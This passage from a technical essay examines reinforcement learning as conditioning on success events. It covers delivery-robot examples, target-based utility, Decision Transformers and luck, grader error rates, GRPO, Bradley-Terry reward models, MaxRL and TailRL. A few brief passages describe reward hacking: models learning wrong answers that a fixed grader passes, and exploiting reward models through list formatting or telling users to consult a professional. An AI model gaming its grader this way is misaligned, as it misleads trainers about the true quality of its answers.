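Fu and colleagues derive both versions for their ALL, AT and ANY queries, and consider the variational one more appropriate when the dynamics are random. Their preference is sensible when a designer sets the event probabilities by hand, as in their experiments with distances to a target, because those probabilities only encode a reward. With calibrated probabilities of a real event, the variational version makes the robot averse to uncertainty about its chances, and so willing to accept a lower chance of success.

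The office may still care how many parcels arrive, and its attitude to risk in that number depends on how the number determines success. Three possible events for the two parcels are:

| Event | Success by the path | Success by the bridge | Odds after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel, picked at random, has arrived | 0.5 | 0.5 | even |
| At least one parcel has arrived | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 for the path |
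| Both parcels have arrived | 0 | 0.5 | always the bridge |

In the first row, success has probability Y/2, where Y is the number of parcels that arrive, as in the faithful labels described earlier. In the other two rows, the same robot with the same calibrated predictor becomes cautious or reckless because the office has asked for something different. Choosing the bridge every time in the last row isn't a mistake, because taking the path achieves nothing if one parcel is useless without the other.

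### Success as reaching a target

In all three events, success means that Y is at least T, the number of parcels the office turns out to need that day. T is equally likely to be 1 or 2 in the first row, always 1 in the second, and always 2 in the third. If the office needs one parcel on 70% of days and two on the rest, the path succeeds 70% of the time and the bridge 50%, so the odds are 1.4 to 1 for the path. The attitude to risk then comes from how often the office needs each number of parcels, which anyone can look up in its records.

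Decision theorists know this as target-based utility. Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi showed in 1996 that the expected utility of a gamble can be read as the probability that it beats an independent random target. Robert Bordley and LiCalzi proposed in 2000 that analysts work with targets in place of utility functions. The link is short. If the target doesn't depend on the gamble, then

P(success) = E[P(T ≤ Y)]

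and P(T ≤ y), as a function of y, does everything that a utility function does. Where it curves upward, the decision-maker seeks risk, and where it flattens out she avoids it.

The optimality variable fits this pattern too. If M is the largest possible reward, O=1 has probability exp(−(M − y)/α) after a reward of y. This is the probability that y reaches a random target whose distance below M is exponentially distributed with mean α. For the two parcels at α=1, conditioning on O is equivalent to working for an office that needs both parcels on 63.2% of days, one on 23.3% and none on 13.5%. At α=0.1, the office needs both on 99.995% of days. Lowering the temperature moves the target towards the best possible result, which is why it makes the robot more decisive and more inclined to take the bridge.

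On this reading, α can be checked by seeing whether the office needs both parcels on 63% of days. But most offices won't match any value of α. An office that needs one parcel on most days has a target that curves the other way, and no temperature reproduces its preference for the path.

The target must also be independent of the gamble, and real targets may not be. Suppose the office needs both parcels on half of all days and none on the others. If its needs are independent of whether the bridge is down, the bridge succeeds 75% of the time. If the days when it needs none are exactly the days when the bridge is down, the bridge always succeeds. The path succeeds 50% of the time either way. We can distinguish these two cases using records of success, but not using a utility function for parcels.

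### Exponential and sigmoid likelihoods

Some researchers have replaced the exponential with another shape while keeping O as an invented variable. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, studies an agent that chooses repeatedly between options whose true values drift over time and which it observes only through noisy rewards. Piray proves that, by the standard measure of what exploring an option is worth, drift makes exploring more worthwhile because there is always something new to learn, and noise makes it less worthwhile because each observation reveals less. Piray then uses control as inference to derive a formula that is easy to compute.

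The formula rests on a sigmoid likelihood. Leaving out discounting, it is

P(O=1|r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r))

which always lies between 0 and 1, so rewards may be positive. As a target, it is centred on zero and usually lies within a few units of it. The curve bends upward below zero and flattens above it, so noise raises the chance of O=1 for a bad arm and lowers it for a good one. An arm worth 1 has a chance of 0.731 without noise and about 0.615 when the noise has a variance of 9. For an arm worth −1, the chance rises from 0.269 to 0.385.

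With the exponential, noise of variance s multiplies the weight of O=1 by exp(s/2) whatever the arm is worth. A variance of 9 multiplies it by 90. If an agent compared arms by these weights, as the policies in the previous sections do, it would chase noise for its own sake. Piray's agents don't do this. They ask how good each arm probably is, given that O=1, and choose the arm with the highest answer. Since the factor is the same for every possible value of an arm, it cancels. What is left is

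estimated value + (uncertainty about the value)/(1 − γ)

where the uncertainty is a variance and γ is the discount factor. Noise and drift both raise this variance, and the formula can't tell which of them did.

Piray tested both agents on simulated problems with four arms, 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. The numbers below are average regret over 1,000 runs, where regret is the discounted reward lost compared with an agent that knows every arm's true value. The second row shows a standard method that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate, using the best of the multiples tried for each problem.

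| Agent | Arms differ in both | Arms differ in noise | Arms differ in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid likelihood | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |
| Standard deviation bonus, tuned | 41.4 | 78.6 | 104.7 |
| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Exponential likelihood | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |

The exponential agent does much worse than one that never explores. Piray blames its inability to tell noise from drift, and the fact that drift doesn't shorten its planning horizon. But the tuned bonus in the second row can't tell noise from drift either, and it comes close to the sigmoid agent. The exponential agent probably does badly mostly because its bonus is so large. At the start of each run the variance is at least 25, so the bonus is at least 500, when arms typically differ by only a few units. Raising the temperature α from 1, its fixed value in the test, to 100 would divide the bonus by 100.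 So the experiment shows that the exponential form can fail badly at an arbitrary scale, but not that it fails at every scale.

The designer also chooses the sigmoid's centre and width, which together determine where the robot seeks risk and where it avoids it. For the two parcels, the probability of the bridge is 0.486 if the sigmoid is centred on 0, 0.5 if it is centred on 1, and 0.535 if it is centred on 2.

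### Return thresholds and luck

When a task has a numerical score, designers often count an attempt as a success if the score passes a threshold. Russo shows that this can help up to a point. In his example there are 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that average. The other 99 average 0.5, but most of their rewards are close to 0 or 1. The default policy picks an arm at random.

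The table shows a simplified version in which all 99 ordinary arms have the same distribution, with a shape in the middle of Russo's range. The default averages 0.504.

| What counts as success | Special arm succeeds | Ordinary arm succeeds | Special arm chosen after conditioning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 0.917 | 0.295 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
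| Reward above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the special arm from the rest more sharply than the faithful label does, and improves the average reward 2.6 times as much. A threshold of 0.99 selects the ordinary arms, because their rewards are sometimes almost exactly 1, while the special arm's rewards seldom are. Conditioning then leaves the robot worse off than the default did. In this version, the switch from the special arm to the ordinary arms happens at a threshold of about 0.97.

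Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. At any state, the gain in true reward from conditioning on a substitute event, divided by the gain from conditioning on the faithful one, is the product of a ratio and a correlation. The ratio is the variation in the chance of success between actions, relative to its mean, under the substitute event, divided by the same quantity under the faithful event. The correlation is between the actions' chances of success under the two events. With a threshold of 0.8, the ratio is 2.6 and the correlation is 1. With a threshold of 0.99, the ratio is 0.97 and the correlation is −1, so conditioning on the substitute loses about as much true reward as conditioning on the faithful event gains.

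The guarantee that conditioning can't lower the success rate still holds at a threshold of 0.99, and the new policy gets rewards above 0.99 more often. But the guarantee doesn't cover the average reward, which is lower under the new policy.

The same thing happens when a user asks for a particular total reward. A Decision Transformer is a neural network trained on recorded trajectories to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that the trajectory went on to collect. The user asks for a high total, and the network chooses the actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that this fails in a simple gambling task, even with unlimited data. One of three actions always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. Asking for more than 1 leads the network to gamble, because every recorded trajectory with a total above 1 came from a gamble. How bad the chosen action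 is depends on the data and the environment, and there is no general limit.

In the two-parcel example, a robot asked to deliver both parcels always takes the bridge and delivers one on average, no fewer than it would by the path. If the bridge is usable only 1% of the time, the robot still always takes it when given the same request, and delivers 0.02 parcels on average. The network has correctly learned that every trip that delivered two parcels went over the bridge, but the request for two parcels filters out the 99 failures for each success.

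*You Can't Count on Luck* proves that such methods can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment. For example, a designer could label each trip with the average result of its route instead of its own result. A request for the highest label, 1, would then lead the robot to the path. Russo blames the mismatch between the event and what the user wants. The two diagnoses are compatible. If the office wants as many parcels as possible to arrive on average, "two arrived" is the wrong event because luck decides whether it happens.

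Even with the right event, records of success make actions look more effective than they are. Each successful trip over the bridge depended on both a choice and lucky timing. A robot that imitates the trip copies only the choice and, as Russo notes, "cannot re-create the luck". The bridge was down on every recorded trip that delivered both parcels, but for the imitating robot it is down only half the time, or 1% of the time, as before.

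In a longer task, luck also affects which situations the robot learns to handle. The keypad from the previous section hardly appears among the successful trips, but the trained robot meets it half the time. If a neural network fits the successful trips well but still types codes at random, its errors barely show in training, and it succeeds on 50.5% of trips instead of all of them.

Russo bounds this kind of loss by the square root of half the training error times a ratio between how often states occur on successful attempts and how often the new policy visits them. The printed formula has the successful attempts in the numerator, which would limit the loss in the keypad example to about 21 percentage points, but the actual loss is 49.5. Inverting the ratio gives a limit of about 50, which holds in this example. When actions have fixed results and every attempt starts from the same state,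 the ratio is 1, because a robot that repeats the successful choices also reaches each state as often as the successful attempts did.

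## Correctness and human approval as events in language-model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the dynamics are deterministic, and exact conditioning and the variational version give the same result.

Real success events are also common in language-model training. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run tests on code, and return 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists these two checks and format rules as the main kinds of "verifiable reward".

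### Right and wrong answers

The usual objective is the familiar one: maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which is the model before this stage of training. The base model is the default policy and β is the temperature. The best policy gives an answer y to a question x a probability proportional to

π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for language-model agents. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). For a base model that is right 20% of the time, the odds rise from 1/4 to exp(1/β)/4.

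| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of right answers | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.405 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | no limit | 1 | 1.609 |

The last row shows the result of conditioning on correctness. A finished answer has a success probability of either 1 or 0, so Bayes' rule gives wrong answers probability zero and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The divergence is −log 0.2, the largest possible for an event with this base rate.

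Right answers keep their relative frequencies in every row. If the base model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by drawing a graph, it still does so after training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the same treatment for a chatbot that must never swear: outputs with a curse get probability zero and all others stay in proportion. (Their printed formula has the 1 and the 0 the wrong way round.)

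Dropping the KL term is different from letting β shrink towards zero. With no KL term, any mixture of right answers is equally good, including always giving the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety distribution collapse, and say that in practice it makes text less fluent and more repetitive. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy instead keeps the right answers in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

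When an event can be checked perfectly, the right value of β is zero, and at zero it doesn't matter whether a right answer earns 1 point or 100. A trainer who sets β to 1 accepts wrong answers 60% of the time from a model that could avoid them. One good reason to keep β above zero is that the grader makes mistakes.

### A grader with known error rates

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the KL penalty as controlling how much the model updates on an observation. On this reading, a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a weak one makes the model update as if the observation were "absolute truth". If someone has measured the grader's error rates, they can use this interpretation to calculate the penalty's strength.

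Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The event is now that the grader passes the answer, and its likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. If 20% of answers are right before conditioning, conditioning on a pass multiplies the odds of a right answer by 19, from 0.25 to 4.75, and raises the share of right answers to 82.6%. Training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the same policy when exp(1/β) is 19, so β must be 1/ln 19, or about 0.34. Experts can check this value by marking a few hundred answers that the grader has already marked.

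| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Likelihood ratio | Implied β | Share of right answers, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.34 | 0.826 |
| 99% | 5% | 19.8 | 0.33 | 0.832 |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.22 | 0.960 |
| 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.18 | 0.368 |

Passing fewer wrong answers helps much more than passing more right ones, because the ratio divides by the rate of false passes.

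In practice the trainer doesn't know which answers are right and has to use the grader's verdict as the reward. The result depends on whether the grader repeats its mistakes. A set of software tests that misses a case will pass the same faulty programs every time. With such a grader, the share of right answers approaches 82.6% as β goes to zero, and no value of β raises it above that. A grader that makes new, independent errors each time it reads an answer gives right answers an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. The matching β is then 0.9/ln 19, or 0.31, and a lower β raises the share of right answers above 82.6%, to 99.95% at β=0.1.

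Fixed mistakes are the more worrying kind, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass. Mroueh cites earlier work in which this "reward hacking" appeared when constraints were checked automatically and the KL penalty was weak. The 82.6% figure rests on the assumption that the base model's wrong answers pass at the measured rate of 5%, and training that favours particular wrong answers can make that assumption false.

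### Measuring reward in standard deviations

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, rescales rewards during training. It draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. A reward of 100 for a right answer therefore has the same effect as a reward of 1, since the standard deviation grows by the same factor.

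For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh shows that each round of GRPO gives a policy in which the odds of a right answer are the base model's odds times

exp(1 / (β √(p(1 − p))))

where p is the success rate after the previous round. This leaves out a small smoothing constant and a limit on step size, and assumes that training solves each round exactly. The table compares the first round with ordinary KL-regularised training, both at β=1.

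| Base model's success rate | Ordinary KL penalty | First round of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.753 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

In this calculation, the hardest question ends up with the highest success rate under GRPO, because a right answer to it is so rare that its reward lies about ten standard deviations above the average. Real training takes small steps and wouldn't change the success rate this abruptly, but the calculation shows how much the effective temperature varies between questions.

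With repeated rounds, the success rate on the question that started at 20% settles at 68.1%. Mroueh proves that this final rate is always above the base model's. On the original reward scale of 1 and 0, the temperature at that point is β√(p(1 − p)), or 0.47. That number depends partly on the model's success rate, but correctness gives no reason to divide by a standard deviation, and β remains a free choice.

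### What a rater's choice measures

Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, have no automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and choose one. A reward model, usually another neural network, then learns scores that predict their choices. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

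The difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds of a real event, a rater choosing the first answer over the second. A difference of 1 means that 73.1% of raters prefer the first answer. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would change the prediction to 99.995%, and a record of 1,000 choices would show that this is wrong. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question changes no prediction, so the choices determine the scale of the rewards but not their zero point. The exponential form needs only the scale, which ordinary preferences don't determine.

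The unit measures disagreement among raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each answer has a true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. If clearer instructions raise agreement on a pair from 73.1% to 95%, the reward gap grows from 1 to 2.94, although the answers are the same. Sun and colleagues add that a normal distribution gives a different formula, so the scale also depends slightly on the assumed shape of the noise.

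Raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that pairs of raters agreed 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another. If all comparisons were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that 80% of raters preferred the better answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. A policy that used this gap at a temperature of 1 would favour the better answer by only 4 to 1.

### Conditioning on "good"

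Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, derive such a policy by conditioning. They introduce a yes/no variable G, which means that the answer is good, and assume that raters choose between two answers in proportion to their probabilities of being good:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = P(G=1|y1) / (P(G=1|y1) + P(G=1|y2))

If the answers are good with probability 0.9 and 0.3, 75% of raters should prefer the first. Fitting rewards to these choices with P(G=1|y) proportional to exp(r/γ) makes the two formulas agree. Conditioning the base model on G=1 then weights each answer in proportion to π0(y|x) exp(r/γ), which gives the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient γ. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels in Bayes' rule, as a shared error in success probabilities did for the delivery robot.

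The temperature γ has no effect if the trainer uses the same value to fit the reward model and to train the policy. When 73.1% of raters prefer one answer to another, the fitted reward gap is 1 with γ=1 and 10 with γ=10, and dividing by γ gives 1 either way. If the trainer instead fits the rewards at γ=1 and then trains the policy at γ=0.1, the odds between these two answers rise from 2.7:1 to 22,026:1, although the ratings support only 2.7:1.

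Whether G is a real event is less clear. Comparisons can't establish that raters choose in proportion to P(G=1|y). Suppose instead that a rater judges each answer separately, and that a comparison counts only when exactly one answer is good. If the answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 of being good, the first wins 95.5% of the comparisons that count. This account also fits the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log-odds of G as the reward. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to ask raters about single answers as well as pairs.

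*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) collects labels that rate each answer as "good", "normal" or "bad". The paper argues that Bradley-Terry scores are relative and give no trusted threshold for accepting an answer. It trains a model to predict a distribution over ratings, and uses the labels to tie parts of the rating scale to absolute quality. Anyone can count the share of answers that raters call good.

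### Preferring an answer to a reference

The other way to set the zero of the reward scale is to use the reward of a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Comparisons measure this event, and its probability is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and r_ref is the reference's reward. Training on the log of this probability, with a KL coefficient of 1, gives exactly the base model conditioned on its answer beating the reference.

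The choice of reference affects how random the policy is. Take two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, equally likely under the base model:

| Reward of the reference | First answer beats it | Second answer beats it | Odds after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 1.46 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 2.51 to 1 |

As the reference gets better, the odds approach e, or about 2.72 to 1, the same odds that exp(r) gives. Conditioning therefore gives the exponential rule when the reference is almost unbeatable.

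With a more ordinary reference, improvements matter less once an answer is good enough. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Raw rewards multiply the odds in favour of the better answer by about 10, while transformed rewards multiply them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish such answers, and they expect noise in the raw reward to cause large shifts.

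If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum of their transformed rewards is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects as one with 0.45 and 0.99, although their raw rewards have the same sum.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the base model's own rewards on each question. At every distance from the base model, models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than models trained on the raw one. They also relied less on two ways of exploiting the reward model, writing everything as a list and telling people to consult a professional.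 Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed zero instead of a reference for each question did worse than using the raw reward. This fits the theory, because raters' choices don't determine where that zero lies.

Both groups nevertheless treat the strength of the update as adjustable. Wang and colleagues raise the probability of "good" to the power 1/γ for "finer grained control" and train at many values of γ, although only γ=1 conditions on the event they define. Pandey and colleagues use γ=1 by default, but vary it to measure how much reward they can get at each distance from the base model. They also average log-probabilities over an answer's tokens instead of adding them. If the average replaces the sum everywhere in their formula, a reward gap of 1 between two 50-token answers multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, so a nominal γ of 1 acts like 0.02.

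The event thus guides the shape of the reward more than its strength. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters. A trainer who fully trusted the reward model's probability for the event would not need to choose the reward's strength. But reward models are imperfect, and results on held-out questions are a sensible way to decide how far to trust one.

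### Adding up success over many problems

So far each question has had its own policy. In real training, the same network answers thousands of questions, and improving on one may hurt another. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p(x), the success rate on problem x. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a method called MaxRL, which maximises the average of log p(x) instead.

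For a single problem, taking the log doesn't change which policy is best, because log p rises whenever p does. The two gradients differ only by a factor of 1/p, as do the gradients of REINFORCE and of imitating successes. With several problems, the two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose one set of network weights solves two problems with probability 0.5 each, and another solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The average success rate is higher for the second set (0.55 against 0.5), but the average log is higher for the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is greater than 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

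The average success rate is the probability of a real event, solving a problem picked at random. The sum of the log success rates is the log probability of another real event, solving every problem with one independent attempt at each. The average suits someone who counts correct answers, while the sum of logs suits someone who needs every answer to be right. Correctness on each problem isn't enough to choose between them.

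Tajwar and colleagues argue for the log by analogy with supervised learning, where networks normally learn by maximising the log-probability of the correct label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same distinction for reward models, which learn from the log-probability of the raters' choices and not from the probability itself. They then expand the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

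If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is called pass@k. The gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

To estimate the gradient, MaxRL draws N answers to a problem, takes the gradient of the log-probability of each right answer, and averages over the right answers alone. If there are none, it skips the problem. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the expected result is the gradient of the first N terms of the series. REINFORCE adds up the same gradients but divides by N, the number of all answers. Drawing more answers makes REINFORCE more precise, while for MaxRL it also changes the objective, bringing it closer to the full logarithm. (The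 version used in practice subtracts a baseline and matches N − 1 terms.)

A derivation in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows why the factor of 1/p doesn't make hard problems dominate without limit. Each method pushes the model from its typical wrong answers towards its typical right ones. With many samples, the strength of that push is p(1 − p) for ordinary reinforcement learning, √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, for MaxRL.

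| Success rate | Ordinary | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training and GRPO give equal weight to a problem the model almost always solves and one it almost never solves. MaxRL gives the second about 100 times as much weight as the first.

### The experiments with MaxRL

Image classification allows a direct check of MaxRL, because one can compute the exact log-probability of the right label. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL came close to training on this exact log-probability when it drew enough samples. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting success rate.

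They next trained a small network of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes, drawing between 4 and 128 attempts per maze. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is a standard method that optimises average success.

A language model with 360 million parameters was trained with RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL on GSM8K, a fixed set of school maths problems, for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and kept improving. Only MaxRL consistently raised pass@k, the chance of solving a problem in at least one of k attempts, above the base model's. Models trained with the other two methods solved more problems with a single attempt but fewer with many attempts.

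The largest experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Both were trained on about 50,000 maths problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per problem, and were then evaluated on four maths benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the base model in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark.

The advertised gain of up to 20 times comes from these tests, in which the GRPO models took between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts as the MaxRL models to reach the same pass@k. This is a reduction in sampling after training, not a 20-fold gain in accuracy or training speed, and it assumes a perfect checker that picks the right answer from the attempts. Someone who takes a single answer from the model gets a much smaller benefit.

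The results support shifting effort to hard problems, since MaxRL also found at least one right answer to a larger share of its training problems. They are weaker evidence for the logarithm specifically, because other weightings that favour hard problems might work equally well. *CurveRL* (2026) says MaxRL introduces the likelihood principle "heuristically". CurveRL chooses its own weights based on how success rates are distributed across the problems. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs a family of objectives between average success and the logarithm.

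Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) object in *SERA* that MaxRL doesn't reach its own objective with a realistic number of samples. When the success rate p is 0.01, 16 attempts contain a right answer only 15% of the time, so the expected gradient is only 15% of the gradient of log p. When p is 0.5, the expected gradient is almost equal to the gradient of log p. MaxRL should multiply the gradient of p by 50 times as much for the hard problem as for the easy one, but the actual ratio is only about 7. Chen and colleagues draw more attempts on hard problems and correct for the extra weight this would otherwise add. With the same total number of attempts, their method solved more maze and maths problems than MaxRL when allowed several tries.

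In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) used MaxRL's weights to train a model to write and solve its own programming problems. In early runs, Yang found no large or consistent difference in final performance between these weights and GRPO's, and kept MaxRL's for their theoretical form. Yang says these runs were not a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence against the results of the larger tests.

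### From right or wrong to a score

Many tasks have a score, such as how much faster a rewritten program runs, instead of a right answer. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, September 2026) extended MaxRL to such scores. For a score between 0 and 1, each threshold t defines the event that the score exceeds t. The average score equals the average of P(score > t) over all thresholds. The paper's method, TailRL, maximises the average of log P(score > t), and reduces to MaxRL when the score is always 0 or 1.

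The TailRL paper interprets its objective in terms of a "quality audit". The model writes a separate answer for each of many evenly spaced thresholds, and passes only if every answer clears its own threshold. TailRL maximises the log-probability of passing, divided by the number of thresholds. In principle, one could run such audits and count the passes.

The audit favours policies whose scores vary. A policy that always scores 0.5 never clears a threshold of 0.6, but one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has some chance of passing, even though its average is the same. In the earlier choice between the path and the drawbridge, dividing the number of parcels by 2 gives these scores, and TailRL would choose the drawbridge. This is sensible when a user can draw many answers and keep the best, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues intend, but a user who takes the first answer has no reason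 to want the extra variation.

TailRL has no temperature and weights all thresholds equally, but the designer's choice of score still affects training. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight is equivalent to reshaping the score with an increasing function. Squaring every score, for example, would keep the ranking of answers the same but give high thresholds more weight. Similarly, scoring programs by speed or by running time can produce the same ranking but different training.

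The TailRL paper reports that TailRL needed 128 to 256 times fewer attempts to match the success RLOO achieved with 1,024 attempts at finding the right place to click on a screen. On code optimisation, TailRL's best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times faster, while GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program. Several of MaxRL's developers also worked on TailRL. Both reported figures, like the earlier 20-fold gain, measure the benefit of sampling many answers and keeping the best.
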